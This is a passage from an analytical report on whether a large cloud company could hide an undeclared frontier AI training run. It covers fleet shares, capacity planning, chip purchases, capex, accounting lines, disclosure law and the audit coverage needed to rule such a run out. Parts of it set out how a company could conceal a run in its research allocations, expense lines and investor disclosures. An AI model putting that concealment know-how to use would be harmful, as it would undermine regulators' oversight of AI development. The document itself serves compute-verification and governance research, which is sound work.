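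Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The result is very sensitive to k because k appears inside an exponential. The original Llama family gives a fivefold gain, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the gain is four- to fivefold and the share falls by a factor of 10 to 12 a year, still within the range above. A different method, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gives a ninefold gain.

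Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. The largest Llama model used to estimate k took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so applying the result to a run of 10^27 FLOP means extrapolating well beyond it. The most capable models since late 2024 have also all been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of their improvement may come from this extra computing during use, which doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

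Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough check on how fast training efficiency improves. Some of its record-setting 2026 models came out six to seventeen months after Grok 4 and were more capable, yet took less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total. This fits a gain of several-fold a year and is hard to reconcile with little or no gain. However, the models come from different companies, and xAI may have trained less efficiently. A threefold yearly gain seems safe to assume for planning, and sixfold is plausible, but the 2028 column could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

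Not every company can use the best algorithms. A hyperscaler that relies on published methods would need more chips to train the same model than one with a leading laboratory.

### If a few laboratories use most of the chips

All these shares are of a company's whole fleet, but the chips available for a hidden run may grow more slowly than the fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI argues that the two companies could come to use most of them. In its illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. They reach about 80% within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three.

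Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth may already be slowing. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Demand for other developers' models could also limit how many chips the two companies get. But both have continued to secure capacity, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from a competitor.

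A hyperscaler can't quietly use chips that its tenants are already using. Suppose a company with a fleet the size of Google's rented 20% of its chips to the two laboratories at the end of 2025 and 80% three years later, while the fleet grew 2.5-fold a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 8.2% of the remaining chips at the start and 2.1% at the end. That is a fourfold fall, compared with a nearly sixteenfold fall in the run's share of the whole fleet, which would end at 0.4%.

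Concentration has the opposite effect for a run inside one of the laboratories. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its computing power every year, the share of its chips used by the same run would fall from 19% at the end of 2025 to about 0.3% at the end of 2028.

Once the laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, growth in the largest runs would also have to slow to roughly that of the fleets, and their share would level off.

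## Whether the run would show in capacity planning

A company has to order AI chips long before it knows who will use them. Its planners forecast how much cloud customers will rent and how much the company's own products will need, decide how much its researchers should get, and hold some chips back for breakdowns and busy hours. Later they compare what each group used with what it was allocated. A training run would show in that comparison if it took chips allocated to somebody else and the resulting gap was larger than the usual quarterly gaps.

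### How Microsoft divides its chips

On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that new chips go first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, the company's AI assistants for office work and programming (Microsoft, 2026). Research and product development come next, and Azure, the cloud business, gets the remainder. Because demand exceeds supply, Azure's sales depend on the size of that remainder, and Hood suggested that investors read the Azure revenue forecast as a guide to the capacity allocated to Azure.

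If Microsoft's researchers needed chips for an extra training run, the chips would probably come out of Azure's supply. Azure's planners would see fewer chips arrive than they expected, though they might not learn why.

Some of the fleet can't be reshuffled this way. Hood said that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already contracted to customers for most of their useful life, and that some of its largest customers had contracted theirs for all of it. A secret run could hardly use those GPUs. If, for illustration, such contracts covered half of the 2.4 million H100e Microsoft had running at the end of 2025, a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.7% of the other half, compared with 1.4% of the whole fleet. A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period would take 27% of that half.

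Anthropic rents its chips, but it faces the same planning problem. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, describes a "cone of uncertainty" caused by long lead times and exponential growth, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview. Axios' *AI's compute wars* explains that a laboratory erodes its margins if it buys too many chips and loses customers to competitors if it buys too few. With forecasts this uncertain, planners expect some gap between planned and actual use.

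### How much the totals move anyway

New chips cause the largest changes in capacity. Microsoft added nearly one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025. A ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP draws about 35 megawatts, or 3.5% of that addition, and a 10^27 FLOP run of the same length draws about 35% of it. Both shares would be higher if measured against the new AI capacity alone, because the gigawatt also includes ordinary servers.

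In October 2025 Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80% within a year, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. If Microsoft was measuring capacity in electrical power, this roughly matches the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. OpenAI's power per H100e fell from about 1.6 to 1.1 kilowatts during 2025, and with the same improvement, 80% more power would support about 2.6 times as many H100e.

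A fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about 26% each quarter. The table starts from the chips each company had running at the end of 2025 and gives how many days of new installations would add as many chips as each run uses.

| Company | Added in the next quarter (H100e) | Days of additions equal to a 10^26 run | Same, 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 880,000 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Microsoft | 620,000 | 4.8 | 48 |
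| Amazon | 460,000 | 6.4 | 64 |
| Meta | 440,000 | 6.7 | 67 |

A week's delay in installations at any of the four companies would leave it short of at least as many chips as a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies. Such delays are ordinary, and Hood warned on the call that Azure's growth can vary with when capacity arrives and comes online. A run of 10^27 FLOP occupies about as many chips as the company would lack after a delay of one to two months. A delay that long would be a serious problem, but it has precedents, such as the trouble with overheating Blackwell racks in early 2025.

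Better software also frees chips that nobody planned to have. Microsoft reported a 50% increase in throughput on one of its largest workloads, the OpenAI models behind its Copilots. With that increase, a workload can do the same work on two thirds of the chips. To free enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the workload would have to occupy 97,500 H100e beforehand, about 4% of what Microsoft had running. Hood said that efficiency gains had allowed Microsoft to move some capacity to Azure during the quarter, which helped Azure grow slightly faster than expected. So plans change within a quarter, though in this case Microsoft put the freed chips to work for paying users almost at once.

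Microsoft's forecasts of Azure revenue roughly indicate how well it can predict its own capacity a few months ahead. In January it forecast that Azure would grow 37% to 38% in the next quarter at constant exchange rates, and it expected currency movements to add about two points to growth in the segment that includes Azure. Azure grew 40%, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If that figure includes currency movements, it was at the top of the expected range.

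Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, or about $25 billion in an average quarter, and one percentage point of annual growth was worth about $180 million a quarter. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost Azure $140 million in sales, or about 0.8 points of growth, which is less than the width of the forecast range. A run of 10^27 FLOP would reduce growth by nearly eight points, far more than the forecast's error. However, Microsoft makes this forecast after it has decided most of the quarter's allocations. The forecasts it uses to order chips cover periods much further ahead and are presumably much less accurate.

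### Failed and idle chips

A company with millions of chips always has some out of service. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of Google's 3.42 million running H100e are down at any moment. That is 171,000, more than five times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. But planners know roughly how many chips are usually down and allow for them, so a run is hard to see only if that number varies a lot. If chips fail in groups of g, the standard deviation of the number out of service is:

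√(N × g × p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of chips in the fleet and p is the fraction out of service.

If chips fail independently, g is 1 and the standard deviation is about 400 chips. But chips that share cooling, power or a network often fail together. The standard deviation is about 13,000 chips for groups of 1,000 and about 40,000 for groups of 10,000. So a run of 32,500 chips would be hard to distinguish from failures only if whole data halls failed together, and a run of 325,000 would be noticeable even then.

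Most outages also end within hours or days, while the run continues for ninety days. If one week's outages are independent of the next week's, the thirteen-week average has a standard deviation of about 11,000 chips, even if chips fail in groups of 10,000. The smaller run uses about three times that many chips, so random failures would not hide a long run well. Late installations and changes in demand would hide it better, because they can last as long as the run does.

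The reserve for busy hours could provide more chips than the failures. If half of Google's running chips serve users and their average load is 80% of the peak, their spare time adds up to about 342,000 H100e, slightly more than a ninety-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs. But companies already use this kind of time. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce its costs, according to Axios. A job that runs in the gaps also has to stop and start, which suits reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data better than pre-training on one large cluster.

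On these figures, several ordinary changes in a fleet are each at least as large as a run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP is larger than most of these changes, and a planner would expect to find a cause for it.

### When every chip has a waiting customer

A cloud company would find it harder to treat 32,500 chips as negligible when customers are queuing for them, as they were in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that when the research firm asked providers that spring for as few as 64 H100s or H200s (a later version with more memory), half had sold out completely. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were subletting parts of their clusters.

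Rental prices rose accordingly. A one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures that gmt8press reported. The price rose 38% even though Nvidia had already replaced the chip with a faster generation. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices in general had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Prices for Blackwell chips rose faster, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

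The shortage probably lasted through the autumn. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May analysis that found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price by about 17% from 1 October, according to Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*, and by late November an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on one index.

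In this market, a company that uses its own chips for a run gives up sales it could certainly have made. At the March price, a run of 10^26 FLOP displaces about $165 million of rentals and a run of 10^27 about $1.65 billion. Hood made a similar calculation in public when an analyst asked why Azure hadn't grown faster than 39%, given Microsoft's spending on chips. She replied that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, its growth "would have been over 40".

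Fortune (2026) reported this as growth well above 39%, which is stronger than what Hood said but may well be right. If Microsoft's fleet was growing 26% a quarter, it added almost 900,000 H100e in those six months. Using even a tenth of them for Azure for a full quarter, at $2 an hour each, would have brought in nearly $400 million and raised growth by about two points. "Over 40" is therefore only a minimum, so outsiders can't use it to work out how many chips went to research.

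Hood's answer is good evidence that Microsoft's management knows what its allocations cost in lost sales, but weaker evidence that anyone would notice a particular run. If a company is already turning customers away, a run makes it turn away a few more, and those lost sales look like all the others. Azure grew 40% and then 43% in the next two quarters. If a run of 10^26 FLOP had taken some of Azure's chips in the second of these, growth would have been about 42%, and investors would still have seen an improvement.

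Scarcity probably matters more when somebody requests the chips. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describing "very tough trades" over projects the company could not pursue for lack of compute. With so many projects competing, a request for 32,500 chips needs a justification that persuades whoever decides between them. It might not need one in a fleet with plenty of spare chips, so this obstacle would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

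### Planned and unplanned runs

Suppose a research division has an allocation of a million H100e, roughly what Google DeepMind's research may have used in 2025. If its leaders decide on a run of 10^26 FLOP before the year's plan is final, they include the 32,500 chips in their request. The division receives and uses a million H100e, so comparing planned with actual use would not reveal the run. The run still displaces sales, but the company accepted that cost when it approved the research budget.

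If the division decides on the run halfway through the year, it can ask for more chips and exceed its allocation by about 3%, but another part of the company then has to give up the same number. Or it can take the chips from its own experiments, which keeps its total on plan and only delays some research.

A research allocation of a million H100e that grows with the fleet gains about 260,000 H100e in a quarter. An eighth of that increase is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, without taking chips from existing work. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than the whole increase, so the division would have to cut existing work or get a larger allocation.

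Some companies also protect research from competing demands. Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even when that makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, another summary of the Rao interview. A run that fits within that minimum wouldn't have to compete with customers during the year. Microsoft's priorities have a similar effect, since research gets its chips before Azure does.

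A company that hides a training run would presumably include it in its capacity plan, so a match between planned and actual use is weak evidence that there was no run. Comparing the two is better at catching a run that part of the company started without telling the rest.

### The label on the work

To find a planned run, someone would have to ask what the research budget paid for. In 2024, OpenAI spent ten times as much on research as on its declared final runs. At that ratio, a hidden run as large as all the declared runs combined would take a ninth of the research compute left after those runs, so its size alone would not distinguish it from a large group of experiments.

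They differ in their labels, and several labels can be accurate for the same chips. Much of reinforcement learning, for example, is both inference and training. An experiment to test a new method at full scale can also produce a usable model, and the company may decide only afterwards whether to keep it. Broader categories are similarly hard for outsiders to separate. Epoch AI notes that frontier AI work at Google and Meta may overlap with other machine learning, such as recommender systems, so even an honest division between the two depends partly on judgment.

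Anthropic has shown how a company might measure and publish such categories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measurements that other developers could adopt, including how a company divides its compute. Anthropic says it included this measurement because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

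The published figure covers one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research took 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the AI-led part of that work, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the report.

Six per cent is probably tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that grew as fast as its spending, fourfold a year, it had about 2.5 million by July. If half of those went to research and development, and six per cent of that half to safety research, then safety research used about 75,000 H100e, more than twice what a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies. So a company that sorts its own workloads can already identify a category within a few times the size of such a run.

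But the 6% does little to rule out a hidden run, because the natural place for one would be the other 94% of research compute. A breakdown that could help rule one out would have to separate final runs from experiments, give total chip-hours as well as percentages, and cover more than a week. A week chosen at random from a year has only about a 27% chance of overlapping with a ninety-day run at all.

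The categories also need definitions that someone else can apply. Anthropic used a classifier, a program that assigns each workload to a category. 박정환 writes that outside verification would require publishing the category definitions alongside the figures and rerunning the classifier on a random sample of the workloads. The rerun would catch a job that the classifier had put in the wrong category, but not one that was missing from the records or had a false description. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessors have, so they could compare a job's description with what the job did.

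## Whether the run would show in chip purchases and published accounts

People outside the company have to rely on quarterly or annual totals of what chip sellers report selling and what the company reports spending. How much a training run changes those totals depends mostly on whether the company already owns the chips.

### What outsiders can see of chip orders

Outsiders learn about hyperscalers' chip orders mainly from what the sellers disclose. US accounting rules require Nvidia to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer, which may be a server assembler rather than a hyperscaler. Nvidia also reports how much it has committed to buy from its own suppliers, which is a rough guide to the total sales it expects. Analysts estimate the rest, with less information about AMD's customers than about Nvidia's, according to Epoch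 AI.

If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, suppliers sold about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The table divides these among the four companies in proportion to the fleets they owned at the end of 2025, and compares each company's portion with the chips a ninety-day run occupies.

| Company | Bought in Q3 2026 (H100e, projected) | 10^26 run | 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million | 1.5% | 15% |
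| Microsoft | 1.5 million | 2.1% | 21% |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 2.9% | 29% |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 3.1% | 31% |

Outsiders couldn't identify a chip order for the smaller run. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 has a 90% range 450,000 H100e wide, fourteen times what the run needs, and that covers only one chip model. Estimating each buyer's share adds more error. Two methods put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales at 21% and 18%. Nvidia probably sold about 6 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so that difference amounts to 180,000 H100e.

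An order for 325,000 H100e is easier to detect. If one company bought them all from Nvidia in a single quarter, its share of Nvidia's sales would rise by about five percentage points. If the deliveries took a year, the rise would be one or two points, which is within the margin of error.

Leaks can give much finer detail than accounts do. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. At Epoch AI's estimated price for a B300, $3 billion buys at most 70,000 chips, or about 177,000 H100e. So Amazon expected this programme alone to supply about five times as many chips every month as a run of 10^26 FLOP uses.

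### Chips already owned and chips bought for the run

If a company uses chips it already owns, the run won't show up in even complete purchase records, because the company doesn't order any chips for it. The four hyperscalers are more likely to do this than to buy new chips, since even a run of 10^27 FLOP takes less than a fifth of the chips any of them had running at the end of 2025.

A company might still want a new cluster, for example because no existing site has enough free chips close together. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 700,000 H100e and cost an estimated $35 billion, including buildings and power equipment, or about $50,000 per H100e. At that price, a new cluster for a ninety-day run would cost about $16 billion for 10^27 FLOP, $1.6 billion for 10^26 and $160 million for 10^25.

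A separate estimate gives a similar result. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. The largest of the three runs draws 350 megawatts, so at that rate its cluster would cost about $14 billion.

Chips are only part of the price of a new site. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, 325,000 H100e would cost about $5.5 billion in B300s. The same capacity in seventh-generation TPUs would cost only $1.7 billion at the price Google pays Broadcom. If Google had an empty, powered building, it could therefore equip it for a run of 10^27 FLOP at a small fraction of the price of a new site.

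### Set against a year's capital spending

Each quarter the four companies tell investors how much capital expenditure (capex) they expect for the year. Fitzgerald (2026) collected their October forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*, and they add up to $720–740 billion for 2026. The table compares the cost of a new cluster with each company's forecast, using the midpoint where the company gave a range.

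| Company | 2026 capex forecast, October | New cluster, 10^26 run | New cluster, 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.2% | 12% |

An unplanned $16 billion cluster would push Google's or Meta's spending above its forecast range, since neither range is that wide, unless other spending came in lower. But all the companies changed their forecasts during the year. Google raised its forecast by $20 billion between January and October, Amazon by $20 billion and Meta by $15 billion at the midpoint. Amazon attributed its increase to the price of memory, and Google attributed its July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity.

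Microsoft's capex forecast fell by $15 billion in July because of an accounting change, not a change in its plans. The company had extended the estimated useful life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Under accounting rules, this turned many of its future leases from finance leases, which count as capex, into operating leases, which don't. The drop was nearly as large as the cost of a new cluster for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

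Quarterly spending is also hard to predict. In July Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the third quarter, but subtracting the other three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total of just over $210 billion suggests it spent about $45 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity by third parties when it cut its forecast for the year by a further $5 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also spent slightly less than analysts expected in the first quarter, which S&P Global (2026) attributed mainly to the timing of chip deployments and construction.

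A $1.6 billion cluster is well within normal forecast error. A $16 billion cluster is about as large as the year's biggest revisions, so analysts would probably ask about it. The company could plausibly answer "faster delivery of capacity", which analysts couldn't check from the accounts. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, which would make the same cluster a smaller share of spending.

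### Where the cost of a run appears

When a company uses its own chips for a training run, the cost is split among several lines of its accounts, and each line also includes a lot of other spending.

| Cost | Where it appears | What else is in the same figure |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and buildings | Capex, then depreciation over several years | Equipment for every other purpose |
| Electricity | Operating costs | Power for the whole fleet |
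| Research by the company's own staff | Research and development (R&D) expense | Salaries, experiments, other products |
| A customer's run | Cloud revenue | Everything else customers rent |
| Capacity rented from others | Lease costs and purchase commitments | Offices, energy contracts, future sites |

Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over its useful life, which Google generally sets at six years for servers and networking equipment. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses equipment and buildings worth about $16 billion, two thirds of it computing equipment. Ninety days of depreciation comes to about $445 million on the equipment, and $53 million on the buildings if they last 25 years. The run also uses 756 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which adds another $53 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. The run therefore adds about $550 million to the expenses in the accounts, a quarter of what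 renting the same chips would cost at November 2026 prices. A run of 10^26 FLOP adds about $55 million.

Even these figures overstate the change in the company's total costs, because chips depreciate at the same rate whether they train a secret model, process customers' queries or sit idle. A run on chips the company already has moves about $500 million from one expense line to another and adds at most the $53 million for electricity.

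In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet includes most depreciation of its technical infrastructure in "other cost of revenues", a line that also covers energy, network capacity, payments for YouTube videos and the cost of the phones it sells (Alphabet, 2026). Under US accounting rules, depreciation on equipment used for research belongs in R&D expense instead. Alphabet also charges its divisions for using shared infrastructure (*FAQs and General Information*), but doesn't publish what each one used it for.

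If the run showed anywhere in Alphabet's published accounts, it would probably be in "Alphabet-level activities", the line used earlier to estimate DeepMind's research computing. That line averaged about $4.2 billion a quarter in 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP that fell entirely within one quarter would add 13% if it came on top of other research. An analyst might notice the increase but couldn't tell it from a hiring spree or a large batch of experiments.

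None of the other three companies separates training from other uses either. Microsoft divides its capex into long-lived assets and short-lived ones, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors. Amazon says how much goes to its cloud division, AWS, and Meta says its spending goes to servers, data centres and network infrastructure. Microsoft and Meta each report R&D expenses as a single total, while Amazon combines research with the cost of running its servers under "technology and infrastructure".

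### Customers' runs and rented capacity

A customer's run counts toward cloud revenue, and it can add more to revenue than an in-house run adds to expenses because the customer pays the full rental price. Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $20.0 billion in the first. A run of 10^27 FLOP, at $2.1 billion, would have been 8.5% of second-quarter revenue and less than half of the increase from the first quarter. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have been 0.8% of second-quarter revenue.

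Whether a run shows in revenue also depends on the type of contract. Alphabet records revenue from pay-as-you-go services when the customer uses them, and spreads subscription revenue over the contract term. If a customer reserves 40,000 chips for three years, the revenue looks much the same whether the customer trains a model on them or leaves them idle.

A cloud company's revenue from an AI developer is also a poor measure of how much training the developer does. Anthropic sells its models partly through cloud companies' platforms. According to Epoch AI, it counts all the revenue from those sales as its own and pays the cloud companies for the computing. So a cloud company's revenue from Anthropic covers chips used to run Claude for other businesses as well as to train it.

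Chips that a hyperscaler rents from others may barely appear in its capex. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A $16 billion cluster would be 1.7% of the purchase commitments. These totals change quickly. *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, from AI industry critic Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, gives $811 billion for an earlier quarter. It also cites a Nikkei estimate that the four companies together have over $1.35 trillion in obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets.

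In some of these arrangements, one company owns the chips and another uses them. Meta, for example, has a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to an outside entity and rent them back, according to 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. At Epoch AI's price for a B300, that is up to 470,000 H100e, more than a run of 10^27 FLOP needs. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that such structures hide obligations from investors. They also make capex a worse guide to how many chips a company can use.

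### What a company must tell investors

Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants often start with the rule of thumb that an error smaller than 5% of pre-tax income is unlikely to be material. Each of the four companies earned more than $80 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, so the threshold for each is more than $4 billion. The table compares several measures of a run's cost with $80 billion.

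| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recorded for a run on owned chips | $5.5 million (0.007%) | $55 million (0.07%) | $550 million (0.7%) |
| Rental value at $2.95 per chip-hour | $21 million (0.03%) | $207 million (0.26%) | $2.1 billion (2.6%) |
| A year's depreciation on a new cluster | $20 million (0.03%) | $200 million (0.25%) | $2.0 billion (2.5%) |

Every figure is below 5%, even for a company that builds a whole cluster, because a $16 billion purchase reduces profit only gradually. In a quarter when a company earns $20 billion, the largest run's rental value is about 10% of earnings, though the cost recorded in the company's accounts is under 3%. A whole research programme could also exceed 5%. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to final runs, the programme behind a run of 10^27 FLOP would have a recorded cost of about $5.5 billion.

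The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has warned companies against relying on the percentage alone. Its Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, from 1999, accepts 5% as a first step but says that a smaller misstatement can be material because of what it conceals. Examples include misstatements that hide a missed profit forecast, affect compliance with regulation or cover up an unlawful transaction. A false entry that hid an illegal training run could therefore be material at $55 million or less.

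But the bulletin is about misstatements, and a company can hide a run without making one. If it records the depreciation as R&D expense, the entry is correct. Companies also don't have to disclose everything investors might find important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A company hiding a training run above 10^26 FLOP could, however, break that rule if it told investors it had no runs that large.

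The possible fine may matter more to investors than the cost of the run. Alphabet's revenue was $229.7 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $14 billion, roughly 250 times the recorded cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Accounting rules require companies to disclose some possible losses, but if nobody has shown awareness of a possible claim, a company generally has to disclose it only when a claim is probable. Hiding a run well therefore weakens the duty to disclose the possible fine.

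### A new accounting rule for 2027

A US rule on expense disaggregation will give outsiders more detail by requiring companies to split each main expense line into components such as employee pay and depreciation. Alphabet must comply in its annual accounts for 2027 and its quarterly accounts from 2028. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first annual figures under the rule will cover the year to June 2028.

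The accounts of companies with a separate R&D line will show how much of it is depreciation. That figure should be a much better guide to research computing than the current total, most of which could be salaries. If a company's research uses a million H100e all year, a run of 10^27 FLOP on those chips takes 8% of their chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes 0.8%. The larger run might show as an unexplained increase if it came on top of normal research, but the smaller one still wouldn't.

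The new figure will still combine final training runs with experiments, and chips with office equipment and other research assets. Rented capacity won't appear as depreciation on the company's own chips. The rule will reveal less at Amazon, because depreciation in "technology and infrastructure" also covers the servers that AWS rents to customers.

### The dispute over uninstalled chips

Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that published accounts show that a great many AI chips aren't running. He infers that about $200 billion of GPUs are waiting to be installed, and believes that hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies take years to install what they buy. On this view, Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases.

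The inference relies on a balance-sheet item called construction in progress, which covers assets a company has acquired but not yet put to use. This includes a server sitting in a warehouse, which the company starts to depreciate only once it is in service. If this item grows by tens of billions of dollars while computing equipment makes up most of capital spending, much of the increase is probably chips.

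Zitron has other evidence for a large backlog. He and the Guardian obtained data from a source who knew Microsoft's GPU capacity. The data showed about 2.2 million chips, worth around $50 billion and drawing about 2 gigawatts. Microsoft spent about $27 billion on short-lived assets in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity were for AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also said the company had chips "sitting in inventory" that it couldn't plug in.

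Some Amazon sites had room for more racks but too little electricity to run them, so the company stored the racks in warehouses. The emails show that one team had no clear forecast for installing them.

Construction in progress includes unfinished buildings, cooling systems and power equipment as well as chips, so it can't be used to count chips. Those other items can take years to complete even when the chips arrive on time. The figure can also grow because a company changes how it buys equipment. Amazon used to pay for racks only once they were in a data centre, so suppliers bore the cost of the wait. Amazon now takes ownership earlier, so the same rack spends longer on its books even if it starts working on the same day. An Amazon spokesperson called storing racks near their destination "best business practice".

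SemiAnalysis disputes a related claim that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Using a model trained on satellite images, the firm found more than 5 gigawatts under construction at two hyperscalers alone. This is good evidence that the buildings are coming, but it doesn't show how long chips wait for them to be finished.

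Even if the four companies owned all $200 billion of uninstalled GPUs, the average wait would be about five months, not years, allowing for growth in purchases. They spent about $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. If roughly 60% of that went on computing equipment, as at Google, they bought about $130 billion of equipment in three months. The wait would be shorter if other companies owned some of the GPUs. Epoch AI already assumes six weeks to six months, so Zitron's total could be right without changing the count of working chips much.

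The Microsoft data are harder to reconcile with that count. Zitron says the 2.2 million chips were mostly H100s and H200s, with some newer ones. They equal 2.2 million H100e if nearly all were the older chips, and about 3.5 million if two fifths were Blackwells. If chips wait three months before they start running, Microsoft should have had about 5 million H100e running by August 2026. A total of 2.2 to 3.5 million would mean that chips wait eight months to a year or more.

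The gap may be due to incomplete data. Zitron couldn't establish whether the data included the chips Microsoft sets aside for OpenAI, which was using 1.74 million H100e from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. Adding a large part of those chips would close most of the gap. Microsoft could settle this by publishing the number of chips it has running, but Zitron had already complained in Where's Your Ed At that hyperscalers don't even disclose how many data centres they have built.

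The table shows how much the answer matters for Microsoft at the end of September 2026, when it owned about 7 million H100e according to the earlier projection.

| Average wait before a chip starts work | Chips running (H100e) | Fleet share, 10^26 run | Fleet share, 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6 million | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 6 months | 4.4 million | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| 12 months | 2.6 million | 1.2% | 12% |

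If Zitron is right about Microsoft, a run would take about twice as large a share of the company's working chips as it would under the three-month assumption. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then be considerably harder to fit in, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would still take only about one chip in eighty.

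## How complete an audit must be to rule out a hidden run

Published accounts can't show whether a large cloud company has trained an undeclared model, so a regulator who wants to rule that out has to send an auditor into the company. The auditor can rule out a run of a given size without searching for it, if the company can show what nearly all its chips were doing and the unexplained remainder is too small for such a run.

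### The required coverage

An auditor can rule out a hidden run only if the share of chip-hours left unexplained is smaller than the share the run would take. A ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 0.65% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, so explaining 99.5% of Google's chip-hours is enough to rule it out, but explaining 99% is not. The table counts all the chips each company owned, including those described as uninstalled, because the auditor also has to confirm that those chips are not in use.

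| Company | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.93% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Microsoft | 99.90% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| Amazon | 99.87% | 98.7% | 87% |
| Meta | 99.86% | 98.6% | 86% |

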